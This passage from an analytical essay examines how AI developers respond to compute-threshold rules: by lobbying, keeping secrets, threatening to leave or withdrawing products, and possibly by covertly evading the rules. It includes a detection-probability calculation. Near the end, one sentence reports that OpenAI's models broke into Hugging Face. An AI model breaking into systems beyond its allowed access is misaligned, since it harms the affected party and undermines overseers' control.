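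$2 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $493 million

A required wait that affects only internal research doesn't directly reduce sales, but it gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't wait. If every developer obeyed, none would fall behind, but a company would gain the most by secretly breaking the rule while its rivals obeyed it. Lobbying could not help with a model that was already finished, because the wait would end before a legislature could act.

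Companies can sometimes change policy faster by lobbying the president. A draft of Trump's executive order on AI security reportedly included a 90-day review before release. According to *Free to Build*, the White House shelved that draft in May 2026 after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The final order asked for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. A developer without that kind of access to the president would not have this option.

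### Secrecy from rivals

A company may still evade a threshold if it worries more about what competitors could learn about its training run than about the regulator. Raising the threshold helps only if the run falls below the new one, and the runs most worth hiding are usually the largest. Lobbying for a particular number could also give rivals a hint about the size of the company's planned run.

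Current laws make fairly little information public, since California protects trade secrets and European developers report their compute only to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act would go somewhat further by creating a public register of large developers. The Canary Institute expected the act to reveal more about firms such as Safe Superintelligence, which the institute described as worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. But a company with almost no revenue would not have to register.

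Companies would reveal far more under the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which would require them to publish the code and outputs from a quarter of their computing. A developer that wanted to protect its methods would do better to lobby for confidentiality than for a different threshold. Legislators can grant confidentiality without exempting anyone, as California has already done.

### Withdrawing openly

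A company that withdraws openly loses sales but deceives nobody, so it avoids the collateral loss that makes evasion damaging. In the known cases of withdrawal, companies either threatened to leave and then dropped the threat, or withheld products because of other laws. None of these companies was responding to a compute threshold alone.

Sam Altman made the best-known threat on 24 May 2023, while European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). He also said that OpenAI would try to comply, and that he had heard the draft was going to be "pulled back". Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, answered that the rules "cannot be bargained", and two days after the threat Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI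 CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

OpenAI stayed, and the final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models. Google and three governments had also pressed for a lighter law, so there is no good reason to credit Altman's threat with the Act's concessions.

Meta went further and withheld products. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. It was mainly concerned about whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data. The Llama 3.2 licence then barred EU-based developers from using the multimodal versions, but not the text-only ones. Meta brought a text-only version of its assistant to Europe in March 2025, after long talks with regulators, but the Llama 4 licence contained the same exclusion the next month.

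Apple has delayed AI features in Europe twice, both times because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported the first delay, which affected Apple Intelligence. Most of those features reached European iPhones the following spring. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that regulators wanted it to give competing assistants access to users' private data without essential protections, and that the Commission rejected all its proposals, including an 18-month transition. The Commission says nothing prevents Apple from launching the product (Hart (2026), in *Apple wants Europe to blink*). Apple gave no launch date for those devices,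 so the delay had won no public concession by then.

Threats to leave California have been vaguer. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state, but did not say the company would leave. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. In September 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving if the state blocked the company's restructuring, but OpenAI denied planning to. That dispute was not about AI safety law, and the restructuring went ahead the next month.

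### When a threat to leave works

A threat to leave strengthens a company's voice, as Hirschman argued, but only if the regulator believes it. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe. If a quarter of that €4 billion is profit, leaving would cost the developer €1 billion a year. The regulator wouldn't believe a threat to leave over a compliance cost of €20 million, but would be more likely to believe one made over a ban on the developer's main product.

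A company loses much less by withholding a single feature than by leaving the market, so Apple's and Meta's threats were easier to believe than Altman's. Customers who miss the feature may also complain to the regulator. But they may just as easily blame the company, and Apple and the Commission have each tried to direct the complaints at the other.

Being able to leave a market easily weakens a developer's voice, and so does having already left. A developer that has left has fewer customers and employees to speak for it, and competitors that stayed may be happy with the rule. The regulator also learns less, because a company that disappears doesn't explain which duty was unreasonable. Microsoft, by contrast, went through the duties one at a time in its papers on the European rules. A company therefore usually gains more from threatening to leave than from leaving, but if it keeps threatening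 and never leaves, regulators will eventually stop believing it.

### No known cases

No case of a developer covertly evading a compute threshold is publicly known. One would expect this if lobbying and compliance were enough for every developer, but also if a developer had evaded a threshold successfully.

How much the silence proves depends on the chance of detection. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that no developer is evading and that exactly one is. With a 5% yearly chance of detection, a year without a scandal lowers the probability of evasion only from 50% to

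(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

If the chance of detection were 90%, the same year without a scandal would lower the probability of evasion to about 9%. Unfortunately, the absence of a scandal is least informative when evasion is most tempting. In the earlier example, evasion became cheaper than lobbying once the chance of detection fell to 0.5%, and at that level an observer would learn almost nothing from a year without a scandal.

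The record is also very short. Few companies have had anything to evade, and the authorities have had little time to look for evasion. Biden's order required reports starting in 2023, but it ended before anyone released a model above 10^26 operations. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and most of Anthropic's models that year did not reach its threshold. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026.

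Outsiders can't do much of the checking. Scher and colleagues note that only some models' compute can be estimated confidently, because public data is lacking, and Kaplan's disclosure showed that outsiders had usually overestimated Claude's compute. An outside estimate above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If a developer declares 8 × 10^25 operations and a researcher estimates 1.1 × 10^26, the figures differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is no more than the average gap Erben and colleagues found between two accepted methods.

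The available evidence would show plenty of lobbying and no evasion whether or not developers were evading thresholds. Lobbying produces letters, registers and spending reports, while an understated compute figure has no direct victim to report it. Some other AI failures do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face reported it five days before OpenAI published its own account. Volkswagen's cheating stayed hidden for years, and a training run leaves the public much less to measure than a car on the road does.
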